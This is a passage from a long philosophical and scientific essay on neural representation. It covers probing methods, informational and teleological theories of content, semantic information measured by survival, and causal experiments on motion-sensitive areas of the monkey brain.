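A probe that does well on both tasks may simply be good at memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

Fernando and Sojakka's 99% score needs this check because the perceptron was scored on the examples it had trained on. With 50 inputs, a perceptron can normally reproduce any labelling of 50 images. The 40 recordings supplied more than 50 frames unless they were very brief, but successive frames of the same ripples are similar, so they are not independent tests. The experimenters could have labelled a random half of the recordings "zero" and the rest "one", then retrained the perceptron. If it still scored 99%, the original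 score would be poor evidence that the ripples separated the two words. Testing the original perceptron on new recordings would be an even better check.

However, a high score on arbitrary labels can reflect information in the internal states as well as what the probe has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although other evidence suggested that it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that internal states can't encode random labels. Each word always has the same label, so a state that identifies the word also determines the label, and the probe only has to learn which label goes with which word.

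Arbitrary labels are more useful when researchers design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which of a language model's internal states will succeed when researchers transplant them. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all the states at each position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On average, the real probes scored 0.284 higher than the second control for one model and 0.263 higher for another, so they were detecting more than position.

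*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, takes high selectivity as a sign that the network "genuinely encodes" the property. That is reasonable if "encodes" means only that the information is present in an accessible form, but high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the information.

Suppose a network learns to name the bird singing in a recording. Some species sing mainly at dawn, so a decoder might recover the time of day from the network's internal states. The same decoder might fail on the raw sound, on an untrained network and on arbitrary labels. The decoder would then pass all three comparisons, even though the network names birds without using the time of day. Li and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which one part of a network contains a model of the world and the output depends only on a different part.

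Deleting internal states would be a crude way to find out which ones the network uses, as the chip's supposed Donkey Kong transistors show. Changing a state to a chosen value is more informative, and players of old video games do this when they cheat. If a player finds the number in the console's memory that records her remaining lives and changes it from three to five, the screen shows five lives and the game ends only after she has lost all five. The code that draws the display and the code that ends the game both use that number as the count of her remaining lives.

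## Magnetic bacteria, frogs and a simulated forager

A video game's count of remaining lives can be right or wrong because a programmer decided what it would stand for, but nobody made such a decision about the magnets inside the bacteria that the microbiologist Richard Blakemore reported in 1975. Each bacterium contains magnetic crystals that align the cell with the Earth's field, like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north along it also swims down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which can harm it. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere have the opposite polarity, so they swim down too.

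A bar magnet held nearby can send a northern bacterium up into oxygen-rich water. In 1986 Dretske asked whether the bacterium's internal magnets would then be misrepresenting anything. They would be if they represent the direction of oxygen-poor water. But if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field, they are still accurate, and the bacterium is unlucky that the field no longer leads to safety.

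The two directions coincide in the bacterium's usual surroundings, so recordings made there can't show which one the magnets represent. Some philosophers hope a better statistical rule will settle such cases, while others appeal to what the magnets are for.

### The strongest dependence

Dretske's early theory can't count the bacterium's ascent as a mistake, because it says a state carries information about something only if it gives that thing a probability of 1. Since bar magnets exist, the alignment of the crystals never makes it certain where the oxygen is, so the alignment carries no information about oxygen and can't be wrong about it. Dretske suggested that a state might acquire its content during a period of learning and make mistakes only afterwards. Artiga and Sebastián write in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that most philosophers think the same difficulties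 arise within the learning period. If a pellet would have set off a young frog's fly detector, the detector never guaranteed a fly, even if no pellet appeared.

Eliasmith (2005), in *A new perspective on representational problems*, adds that no measured probability of this kind is ever exactly 1, so by Dretske's rule no recorded neuron carries information about a stimulus. Only an observer who knew everything about the stimulus and the conditions could confirm that the rule was met, but an animal can use only its own sensory activity.

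On Eliasmith's own theory, a state refers to whichever of its causes it depends on most strongly, taking all stimulus conditions together. He points out that experimenters usually measure only part of this dependence. A neuroscientist who chooses the stimulus asks how probable the response is. The animal has the response and needs to know how probable the stimulus is. Bayes' rule connects the two:

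P(stimulus given response) × P(response) = P(response given stimulus) × P(stimulus)

The last term, P(stimulus), is easy to overlook. If an experimenter shows a cell the same stimulus every time, P(stimulus) is 1, so every response will seem to indicate that stimulus.

Marius Usher's 2001 version has two conditions. The thing must make the state more probable than any other thing does, and the state must make the thing more probable than any other state does. Suppose that one brain state responds to all mammals and another mainly to dogs. The "mammal" state doesn't represent dogs, because the "dog" state makes a dog more probable. Rupert's 1999 theory used only the probability of the state given the thing, and covered only natural kinds.

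### Flies and pellets

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving spots. These cells became known as "bug detectors", although a frog will also snap at a pellet thrown past it.

Suppose that a fly is in view at 9% of moments and a pellet at 1%, never both together. The cell fires with probability 0.9 when either is present and 0.02 when neither is. It therefore fires at 10.8% of moments:

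(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.02) = 0.108

The table compares three things that the firing might represent.

| Candidate | P(firing given candidate) | P(candidate given firing) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 bits |
| Pellet | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 bits |
| Small dark moving thing | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.32 bits |

If the cell represents the candidate with the strongest dependence, it represents small dark moving things. A pellet is small, dark and moving, so a frog that snaps at one has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The opening section illustrated it with a "cow" state that sometimes responds to horses, and *How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith, 2000) uses a "dog" state that a cat sometimes sets off.

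The probability of a candidate content given the firing is a poor guide by itself, because widening the content can never lower that probability. For example, "Either something is there or nothing is" has a probability of 1. Mutual information avoids this problem, because a statement that is always true shares no information with anything, but it is still higher for the wider content here.

The other rules don't single out the fly either. All three candidates make the cell fire with probability 0.9, so none of them meets Usher's first condition. Rupert allows a state to represent several kinds of thing if their rates are roughly equal and well above the rest. If pellets count as a kind, the content is "fly or pellet", so the frog is again right when a pellet makes the cell fire.

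Brian Skyrms, in his 2010 book *Signals*, does not look for a single winner. On his account, the informational content of a signal is the list of changes it makes to the probabilities of all the possible states. For each state, the change is

log₂ [ P(state given signal) / P(state) ]

When the frog's cell fires, the figures for a fly and for a pellet each rise by 3.06, and the figure for "neither" falls by 2.43. These changes describe the statistics completely, without forcing a choice between fly and pellet that the statistics can't support.

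Skyrms says that a signal misinforms when it raises the probability of something that isn't the case. A firing caused by a pellet misinforms because it raises the probability of a fly from 0.09 to 0.75. But a firing caused by a fly also misinforms, because it raises the probability of a pellet from 0.01 to 0.08. Every firing misinforms by this definition, so it doesn't set the pellet apart from the fly. Skyrms also describes a more familiar kind of content, in which a signal rules out some states by reducing their probability to zero. Jonathan Birch objected in 2014 that this content can never be false, because a signal never rules out a state that sometimes occurs with it.

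### Objections from mimics, faces and echoes

Artiga and Sebastián argue that no adjustment to the probabilities will be enough. They consider predators that avoid both bees and harmless droneflies, which look like bees. Suppose that the brain state that causes the avoidance occurs in 60% of encounters with either insect, and that 40% of the insects are bees and 60% are droneflies. Droneflies then cause 60% of the state's occurrences. It seems natural to say that the state means "bee" and is wrong more often than it is right. But Usher's first condition gives a tie between bees and droneflies, and it would favour droneflies if bees came to look slightly less like typical bees.

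Rupert accepted a similar result. He suggested that if a female's mate-choosing state responds more reliably to males of another species, it may represent those males. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this makes the behaviour mysterious, because a predator has no reason to avoid insects that it represents as droneflies. Their reply is persuasive, but it depends on what avoidance does for the predator, which a purely statistical theory leaves out.

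They also complain that these theories make content depend on how common things are, so we could change what an animal represents "by simply killing some bees". This is a fair objection to any rule based on the probability of a bee given the brain state, but it doesn't apply to Rupert's rule or to Usher's first condition, which don't depend on how many bees there are.

The two switches in the opening section illustrated their second objection. Cells in the fusiform face area, a region of the visual cortex, would represent earlier activity in the visual system instead of faces, because they normally depend more strongly on that activity. To avoid this, Eliasmith excludes anything that the brain's own computations link to the representation. Artiga and Sebastián reply that computations are often defined as operations on representations, so we would need to know which states were representations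 before applying the rule. The rule also fails to exclude some external candidates, such as the light reflected from a face, and it rules out too much, since some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body.

Usher's second condition has trouble when two states represent the same thing. If a ball rolls behind a screen, someone may track its path by sight and sound at once. Under this condition, only the brain state that makes the path more probable would represent it. Allowing near-ties, as Rupert does, would let both states count. But if near-ties count as shared content, the theory can't distinguish a state that means "bee or dronefly" from one that means "bee" and is often mistaken.

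Finally, choosing the strongest dependence settles at most what a representation is about, not which things are representations. Tree rings also depend on one cause more than any other, but we don't say that they represent it. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that a theory of content needs something besides information, and they suggest biological function.

### What function adds

A heart that stops beating has failed to perform its function, and this would be so even if most hearts had stopped. Many philosophers define a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Teleosemantics applies this idea to internal states. If the frog's ancestors survived because the cell's firing led them to catch flies, then the cell fails to perform its function when its firing leads a frog to catch a pellet.

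This standard doesn't depend on how common flies and pellets are. If pellets came to be present 9% of the time and flies only 1%, three quarters of the cell's firings would be responses to pellets, and all of those would still be errors. Millikan, whose radiation alarm example Bechtel borrowed, gives the biological case of sperm, very few of which ever fertilise an egg, although that is what they are for.

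Appealing to function still leaves a problem, because the history of selection doesn't obviously show whether a frog's cell is for detecting flies, food or small dark moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly, and nearly every fly was food, so a cell that helped a frog catch one helped it catch the others.

Millikan answers by looking at the consumer, the part of the frog that uses the firing. The firing makes the tongue strike, and the strike feeds the frog only if there is food in front of it. On her view, the firing represents the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains its evolution. The cell therefore represents food, and firing at a pellet is an error. By the same reasoning, the bacterium's magnets represent the direction of oxygen-poor water, and a bar magnet makes them misrepresent it.

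Karen Neander looks instead at the part that produces the state. The frog's visual system can't respond to nutrition as such. Evolution favoured frogs whose cells responded to small, dark, moving things, and on her view that is what the cells represent. A cell that fires at a moving pellet is therefore not in error, but a damaged cell that fired at a large pale stone would be. She argues that this content fits the way neuroscientists explain the frog's vision. If we treat the bacterium the same way, its magnets represent the local field, and do so correctly even beside a bar magnet.

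Each view allows for error, but they disagree about the cases that prompted the question. The content Millikan assigns explains why striking at flies benefits a frog, while the content Neander assigns explains which objects make it strike. A biologist might want both explanations, and we can't choose between them by looking at the history of selection.

Dretske concluded in 1986 that the bacterium was too simple for there to be a definite answer about what its internal state represents. Suppose instead that an animal can detect flies by sight or sound and can learn new signs of them. No fixed list of sights and sounds will match its "fly" state over its lifetime, but all the signs will still be signs of flies. *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gave learning a larger role. On its account, a state comes to represent something when learning gives the state control over a movement because the state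 indicates that thing. For example, a rat might learn to press a lever when a tone sounds because pressing it then brings food. The brain state that indicated the tone now has the function of indicating it. But learning can also leave open what a state represents. If a light always came on with the tone, the rat's rewards would not show whether the state was supposed to indicate the tone or the light.

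### A duplicate without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and, by chance, rearranged its molecules into an exact copy of him. The same accident could produce a copy of a frog. The copy would strike at flies and live on them, and would be physiologically indistinguishable from an ordinary frog. Theories that base function strictly on history have the odd consequence that the copy's cells would have no functions, represent nothing and never be wrong, because natural selection did not shape them.

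Millikan accepts this. Defenders of her view add that a scientific theory describes what actually exists, and no such frogs exist. That is a reasonable reply to an appeal to intuition, but it is less effective against the objection that content is supposed to help explain behaviour. The two frogs behave alike for the same immediate reasons, so a content that only one of them has can't be one of those reasons.

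In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea offers a wider notion of function. A system must produce an outcome robustly, meaning from a range of starting points and despite disturbances, and something must have stabilised that outcome. Natural selection can do this, and so can learning or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. The duplicate frog has no functions in its first moment. Once it has fed itself for a while by catching flies, catching them has become a function, because it partly explains why the frog is still alive.

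On Shea's account, an internal state still needs a history to represent something, but a short one is enough. The account also covers abilities that an animal learned rather than inherited. The drawback is that the frog's first successful strike involves no representation while a later one does, even if the same events happen in its brain both times. Anyone who finds Davidson's example convincing will think that the first strike should count too.

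### Is the bacterium too simple?

Millikan's theory attributes content to bacteria, which some critics take as a sign that it is too generous. Artiga has defended such theories against this charge. Alex Morgan points to plants, many of which have an internal daily clock that prepares them for dawn and can run fast or slow. He argues that if having accuracy conditions is enough for content, then organisms without minds have content too, so it can't be what distinguishes minds from everything else.

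Tyler Burge argued against the generous view in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He holds that a bacterium's sensitivity to its surroundings and the function of that sensitivity fully explain what it does, so calling one of its states accurate or inaccurate adds nothing to the explanation. He also denies that functional failure is the same as error. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle will usually be running from the wind, but if the rare exception is a fox, its alarm system is still fulfilling its function despite the false alarms, because selection favours results rather than accuracy as such.

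Burge holds that representation begins with perception, and that perception requires constancies, which are capacities to track a feature of the world while its effect on the senses changes. A fly twice as far away casts an image half as wide on the retina, but an animal with size constancy still responds to the fly's actual size. Toads appear to do this to some extent when they hunt, so they may have representations by his standard. The bacterium doesn't, because its crystals respond only to the magnetic field where they are.

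Morgan objects that Burge still explains representation through conditions of accuracy, which the plant's clock also has. This is a problem for Burge's definition, but it doesn't undermine his point about explanation. The bacterium is a weak example for the generous side. Its crystals turn it mechanically, and even a dead cell lines up with the field. No part of the bacterium detects the crystals' direction and then steers by it, so the crystals are more like the brake cable than a stored estimate. Microbiologists have also found that many of these bacteria sense oxygen directly and use the field mainly to confine their search to a line. If one of them has a state that represents oxygen, that state is more likely to be in the oxygen sensor than in the crystals.

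### Scrambling the correlation

We can learn little from historical theories about a system whose past is unknown. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a test that doesn't depend on evolutionary history. They ask whether a system would maintain itself as well if its states no longer matched its surroundings.

They start with the joint probabilities of the system's states and the environment's states. They then replace these with

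P(system) × P(environment)

Each state of the system and of the environment is as common as before, but the two are no longer correlated. The laws of motion are also unchanged, so any difference in how long the system lasts is due to the lost correlation. Friston's lesions, by contrast, removed far more than information, because they stopped particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry.

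Some birds hide food and remember where they put it. If we swapped these birds between forests, each bird's memory would be accurate only for the forest it had left, and more of them would starve. Swapping rocks between fields would not change how fast they crumble. A hurricane needs energy to flow from warm water to cold air, but if we moved it to another patch of warm sea, it would be about as likely to last another hour.

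Kolchinsky and Wolpert also destroy only part of the correlation, because destroying all of it doesn't show which part mattered. They group the environment's states and keep only the system's information about which group the current state is in. They define the system's semantic information as the smallest amount of information that leaves it just as well off.

The simulated agent lives in a row of five locations and starts in the middle, at location 3. Food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent has an internal target, which at the start always matches the food's location. It moves towards its target, eats if it comes within one step of the food, and dies if it goes too long without eating.

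The target and the food share log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Not all of this helps the agent. If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it without moving, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. These cases have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives

0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 1.37 bits

The remaining 0.95 bits could disappear without harming the agent.

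Scrambling the whole correlation does harm the agent. The food is at one of the ends 40% of the time, and a randomly chosen target then leaves it out of the agent's reach in three cases out of five. The agent starves about 24% of the time, whereas before it almost always ate. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by how low the system's entropy is, not by its chance of survival, and they put the loss of viability at 22.1 bits. The size of this figure comes mainly from their choice to give the dead state an entropy of 100 bits, which means a 24% chance of death should lower viability by roughly 24 bits. Had they chosen 1,000, the information would have seemed about ten times as valuable, although the agent would have starved just as often.

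In a second version, the agent moves away from its target. It now starves whenever the food is at one of the ends, and it would do better with a random target. The value of its information is about −13.7 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that misrepresentation arises in their theory when this value is negative. But this agent's target matches the food's location perfectly at the start, so the agent is using accurate information disastrously rather than being misinformed.

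The test works better for the frog. Suppose swallowing a pellet neither helps nor harms it, and every snap takes the same effort. We can then group pellets with empty moments, so that the cell responds to both with the same low probability of about 0.03. The frog catches as many flies as before and snaps as often, so it is no worse off. The remaining information is 0.28 bits, the amount the firing shares with flies. The extra 0.04 bits that made "small dark moving thing" the best statistical match don't affect the frog's survival.

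This picks out flies without referring to the frog's ancestors, and it would give the same result for the duplicate from the swamp. It can't distinguish flies from food if every fly is edible and nothing else is. It also doesn't make a snap at a pellet an error, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a state's content as a set of probabilities for the environment, and the firing only assigns a low probability to a pellet.

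### How accurate a forager has to be

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to an agent that searches for food on a two-dimensional plane. The forager burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when it runs out. It travels in a straight line until food comes within its sensor's range R, then turns towards the food. It collects any food within a smaller distance r.

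They scrambled the correlation by adding noise to the sensor. With noise η, the forager's heading is wrong by a random angle of up to 180° × η in either direction. Each detection then supplies

log₂(1/η) bits

about the direction of the food. At η = 1 the heading is random and the sensor supplies nothing. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels and recorded how long the foragers lived.

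Small errors hardly mattered, because the forager collected food from a distance and could aim slightly to one side of it. When the food is at the edge of the sensor's range, the largest error with which the forager is sure to collect it is the angle whose sine is r/R. In the main simulations R was four times r, so this angle was about 14.5°, which corresponds to η ≈ 0.08 and 3.6 bits. Accuracy beyond 3.6 bits only shortened the route a little, but with less than that the forager began to miss its food and its expected lifetime fell steeply.

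The threshold depends only on the two distances. It stayed in the same place when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or gave it other ways of searching, such as a random walk. Speed did affect how much the forager had to lose. A forager with a useless sensor still runs into food by accident, and its expected lifetime is

(starting fuel / fuel burned per unit of time) / (1 − v/v*)

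where v is its speed and v* is the speed at which accidental finds would keep it going indefinitely. With half a tank and a speed of 0.4v*, it lives for about 0.83 of the time that a full tank would last.

By changing the correlation, these experiments show that the forager uses information about direction and how much of it the forager needs. They do not show that its heading represents the food in Ramsey's demanding sense. Scrambling the link between a bicycle's brake lever and its pads would also shorten cyclists' lives, but the lever does not represent the pads in that sense.

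### Survival as a yardstick

Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as endogenous, meaning that it belongs to the system rather than being imposed from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, by contrast, describe their own measure as the scientist's choice. They defend that choice by arguing that continued existence can be defined for any physical system and that almost any other goal depends on it. They also admit that low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, since a frozen corpse may have less entropy than a living animal.

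The scientist also has to choose a time period and starting conditions, and these can change the result. Hurricanes seem to need no information because Kolchinsky and Wolpert exchange them only between patches of warm sea. If the surroundings included cold land, where hurricanes seldom occur, the exchange would destroy many of them, and the correlation between storms and warm water would count as semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the conditions under which a system's information is most valuable. That would make the choice less arbitrary, but hurricanes might then count as having semantic information.

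The test has the same weakness when we apply it to living things such as hares. Suppose white hares live on snow and brown ones in woodland. If we exchanged them at random, foxes would catch more of both. The colour of a hare's coat helps only as camouflage, but by this test it carries semantic information about the ground, even if nothing in the hare responds to the colour or uses it to decide what to do.

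Measuring information's value by survival also misses information that serves other ends. A Pacific salmon returns to the river where it hatched, spawns and dies within weeks. Scrambling its memory of the river might lengthen its life, so the memory would have a negative value, even though the salmon might leave no offspring without it. Measuring reproduction instead would correct this case, but not the case of someone who remembers the plot of a film she saw as a child. Scrambling that memory would probably affect neither her survival nor the number of her children, but she would start to give wrong answers about how the film ended.

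## Neurons that respond to visual motion

Survival is a slow and imprecise test of what an internal state does. An experimenter who trains a monkey to report what it sees can check within seconds whether changing its brain activity changes its answers. The neuroscientist in the opening section could tell the direction of drifting dots from a monkey's brain activity, but she never altered that activity. Other researchers have since done so, and found that the activity that best predicts a monkey's answers is not always the activity the monkey needs to do the task.

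### One cell against the whole animal

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the task, in which a monkey watches a patch of flickering dots. Some of the dots shift in the same direction while the rest reappear at random. After a second or two the dots vanish and two lights come on, one for each of two opposite directions. The monkey looks at one of the lights to report which way the dots moved, and gets a drink if it is right. The monkey's threshold is the percentage of dots that must shift together for it to be right on 82% of trials.

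The researchers recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), where more than 90% of cells respond more strongly to one direction of motion than to others. They placed the dots in the receptive field of the cell being recorded, which is the part of the visual field to which it responds. The dots moved at the speed that produced the cell's strongest response, in either its preferred direction or the opposite one.

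In *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989) turned a cell's firing into answers by imagining an observer who compares the cell with an "antineuron", identical except that it prefers the opposite direction, and picks the direction preferred by whichever fires more. With this rule, one cell had a threshold of 4.4%, while the monkey's threshold on the same trials was 6.1%. Of 60 cells in two monkeys, 76% had thresholds within a factor of two of the animal's. They reported that most cells were at least as sensitive as the monkey.

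The comparison favours the cell, because the imaginary observer knows which cell to watch and which direction it prefers. Even so, it is puzzling that the monkey's threshold isn't much lower than a single cell's, since averaging 100 such cells with independent errors should make it about ten times lower. Part of the explanation is that the cells' errors are correlated. In 1994 Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome recorded from pairs of neighbouring MT cells and found an average correlation of about 0.12 between their responses to the same stimulus. With that correlation, averaging 100 cells lowers the threshold by a factor of only 2.8, and adding more cells can't raise that factor above 2.9.

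### Choice probability

When few dots move together, a monkey gives different answers to the same stimulus on different trials. Britten, Newsome and colleagues asked in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* whether a cell's firing predicts these differences. The choice probability is the chance that the cell fired more on a trial where the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction than on a trial with the same stimulus where it chose the opposite direction. It is 0.5 if firing and choice are unrelated and 1 if firing predicts the choice perfectly.

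Suppose a cell fired 9, 12 and 15 times on three trials when the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction, and 8, 10 and 14 times on three when it didn't. There are nine ways to pair a trial from the first group with one from the second, and the first has the higher count in six of them, so the choice probability is 6/9, or about 0.67.

In 299 MT cells from four monkeys, the average choice probability was about 0.55. The cells fired only about 7% more when the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction. Random differences between dot patterns did not explain this link between firing and choice, because it was just as strong when the monkey saw the same pattern every time. The link disappeared when the dots lay outside the cell's receptive field.

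Britten and colleagues took this as a sign that the monkey uses these cells to decide. The difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and then stayed constant. They argued that if the decision were feeding back to MT, the difference should have grown as the decision formed.

That argument is reasonable, but a bias already present when the dots appeared could also produce an early and steady difference. Britten and colleagues found no difference in firing before the dots came on. This counts against some such biases, but not against one that affects only how a cell responds to dots. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* warns more generally that choice probabilities may come from feedback from later stages.

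Shared errors are a further difficulty. Suppose the monkey averages some cells and chooses according to the result. If a cell's firing correlates with that average at ρ, and both follow bell curves, then

choice probability = 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2)

Let the monkey average 100 cells, every pair of which correlates at 0.12. Each of the 100 then correlates with the average at 0.36 and has a choice probability of 0.66. Now consider a cell that the monkey ignores, but which shares the same correlation of 0.12 with each of the 100. It correlates with the average at 0.33, so its choice probability is 0.65. An experimenter would need an enormous number of trials to tell the cell that contributes from the one that doesn't. (Real values in MT are lower than both, probably because more noise enters after the averaging.)

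### Adding a signal

To find out whether the monkey uses MT, Newsome and colleagues had to change the activity in MT. Neighbouring MT cells prefer similar directions, so a weak current through an electrode can excite a group of cells with mostly similar preferences. The researchers applied 10 microamps on a randomly chosen half of the trials, while the dots were on screen, and compared the monkey's answers with and without the current.

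At one site, the current changed the monkeys' answers as much as adding 7.7% more dots moving in the cells' preferred direction would have. At another, the effect was equivalent to adding 20.1%. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted the answers towards the stimulated cells' preferred direction. If the direction of each shift had been random, at least 29 of the 30 shifts would be towards the preferred direction about three times in 100 million.

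In one case, neurons at two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart responded most strongly to opposite directions of motion, and stimulating the two sites shifted the monkey's answers in opposite directions.

This supports a stronger conclusion than decoding does, because a decoder would have worked equally well on a cell that the monkey ignored. The researchers knew from recordings which direction each group of cells responded to most strongly, so they could predict which wrong answer the monkey would give. General confusion would have made the monkey less accurate without favouring either direction.

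But pulling a bicycle's brake cable also has a predictable effect, and we don't need to say that the cable represents anything. Two details make MT less like the cable. First, the current had little or no effect when the dots appeared outside the stimulated cells' receptive field, so later stages seem to use these cells only when the monkey is judging motion in their part of the scene. Second, the eye movements varied widely from site to site and weren't tied to particular directions of motion, which suggests that the current changed the monkey's evidence rather than simply triggering an eye movement. Someone who accepts Ramsey's strict standard could still call MT a relay with a switch, but its signals behave like evidence about direction.

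Damage to MT supports the same conclusion. Newsome and colleagues injected a toxin that destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT in one hemisphere. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together as before to judge the direction of motion on the affected side of its visual field. It did as well as before on the other side, and it could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes on the affected side. With daily practice, it recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT in one hemisphere, improved but never recovered completely.

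### A better predictor that the monkey could do without

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) lies later in the pathway from the eyes to eye movements. While a monkey watches the dots, the firing of many LIP cells rises or falls steadily, and faster when the motion is stronger. A running total of the evidence would behave the same way, and for years many neuroscientists thought that LIP either computed this total or reflected one computed elsewhere.

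Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from MT and LIP and then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops cells from firing. The average choice probability was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. By the formula above, a typical MT cell shares less than 1% of its variation with whatever determines the choice, while a typical LIP cell shares about 19%.

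Silencing had the opposite pattern of effects. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5%. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, it fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys did not start to favour either side. The results are compatible with a loss of up to roughly 9%, which is still far smaller than the loss from silencing MT.

Katz and colleagues confirmed with electrodes that the drug silenced cells in LIP. It also changed the monkeys' behavior in a second task, in which they could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward. With LIP silenced, the monkeys chose the target on the affected side about 9% less often, and their aim was less accurate when they did choose it.

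The contrast between the two areas makes sense because many MT cells each contribute a little to the choice, so none of them predicts it well, while a later area that only receives the result of the decision can predict it very well. Similarly, a clerk's record of a jury's verdict matches the verdict better than any single juror's vote does, even though the jury would reach the same verdict without the clerk.

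Activity of this second kind may be common. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, 2025) covers more than 600,000 neurons in 279 brain areas of mice that turned a wheel to report where they saw a striped patch. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere the group recorded. It seems unlikely that the mice needed all of it to decide.

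### Replies on behalf of LIP

Katz and colleagues had placed one of the two answer targets in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells served, and the dots elsewhere. They pointed out that nobody had yet silenced LIP with the dots in that part. Zhou and Freedman (2019) did this in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*. The monkeys became slower and less accurate, and silencing LIP impaired them more when the dots were in that part of the visual field than when the targets were. Zhou and Freedman concluded that LIP helps to evaluate what the animal is looking at and contributes less to deciding where to move.

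The usual version of the task makes these two jobs hard to separate, because the monkey answers with its eyes. If a cell fires more before the monkey looks left, its activity may reflect the judgement that the dots moved left or the plan to look there. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* reviews experiments by David Freedman's group in which monkeys answered with their hands instead. LIP activity still reflected their decisions about the motion's category.

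Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, kept the dots away from the affected side, as Katz and colleagues had, but silenced about one and a half times as much tissue. They also analyzed the first hundred trials after silencing separately. Two of their monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged the order of two flashes. After silencing, all four tended to avoid the target on the affected side. When that target was correct, they chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 80–100% for the other target.

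The bias then faded, usually within about 500 trials, and was weaker in later sessions for the three monkeys that received muscimol. The silenced cells had not recovered. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still preferred a treat on the unaffected side when offered two at once, so the improvement was specific to the practised task. Other cells had apparently taken over, although Jeurissen and colleagues do not know which.

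Averaging over a whole session can hide an effect like this. If a bias starts at 20 percentage points and falls steadily to zero over the first 500 of 1,000 trials, it averages only 5 points across the session. Katz and colleagues checked for change within and across sessions and found none, but Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough LIP cells working to compensate almost immediately.

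Their result shows that LIP does play a causal role after all, but not that it keeps the running total of motion evidence. Silencing MT made the monkeys worse at telling the directions of motion apart. Silencing LIP mainly made them avoid one side, as if they thought a reward there had become less likely, and its effect on their sensitivity to motion varied between animals. A monkey that neglected one target would behave the same way even if another area had added up the motion evidence normally.

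### When silencing an area changes nothing

A null result counts against the specific claim that the animal can't do this task without this tissue, but only if the experimenter shows that the drug silenced the relevant cells, that the test could have detected an effect of the expected size, and that she tested the animal before it had time to adapt. Katz and colleagues met the first two conditions fairly well for the tissue they reached. Jeurissen and colleagues cast doubt on whether Katz's group reached enough of the tissue and whether they tested the animals before they had time to adapt.

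Even if silencing the area had no effect at all, the area could still contribute when it is working. If two people carry a table that either could carry alone, the table stays up when one lets go, but both were bearing weight. As Jeurissen and colleagues write, "causation does not imply necessity". An area can also look essential only because silencing it disrupts other areas that depend on it. The chip's supposed Donkey Kong transistors show how misleading a successful lesion can be.

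Stimulating neurons tests whether later stages respond to a change in their activity, while silencing them tests whether the animal can do the task without them. In the dot task, later stages do respond to changes in MT activity, and the animal does need MT, at least for a while after the damage. Microstimulation of LIP also biased monkeys' choices in an earlier experiment, but Katz and colleagues note that a current can excite connected areas as well as its target.

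### Decoding from brain scans

Researchers can rarely stimulate or silence human neurons, so studies of people often depend on decoding alone. A functional MRI scanner tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. In 2005 Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong used such measurements from visual cortex to decode the tilt of stripes that people were viewing. In many studies since, researchers have used similar results to infer what a brain area represents.

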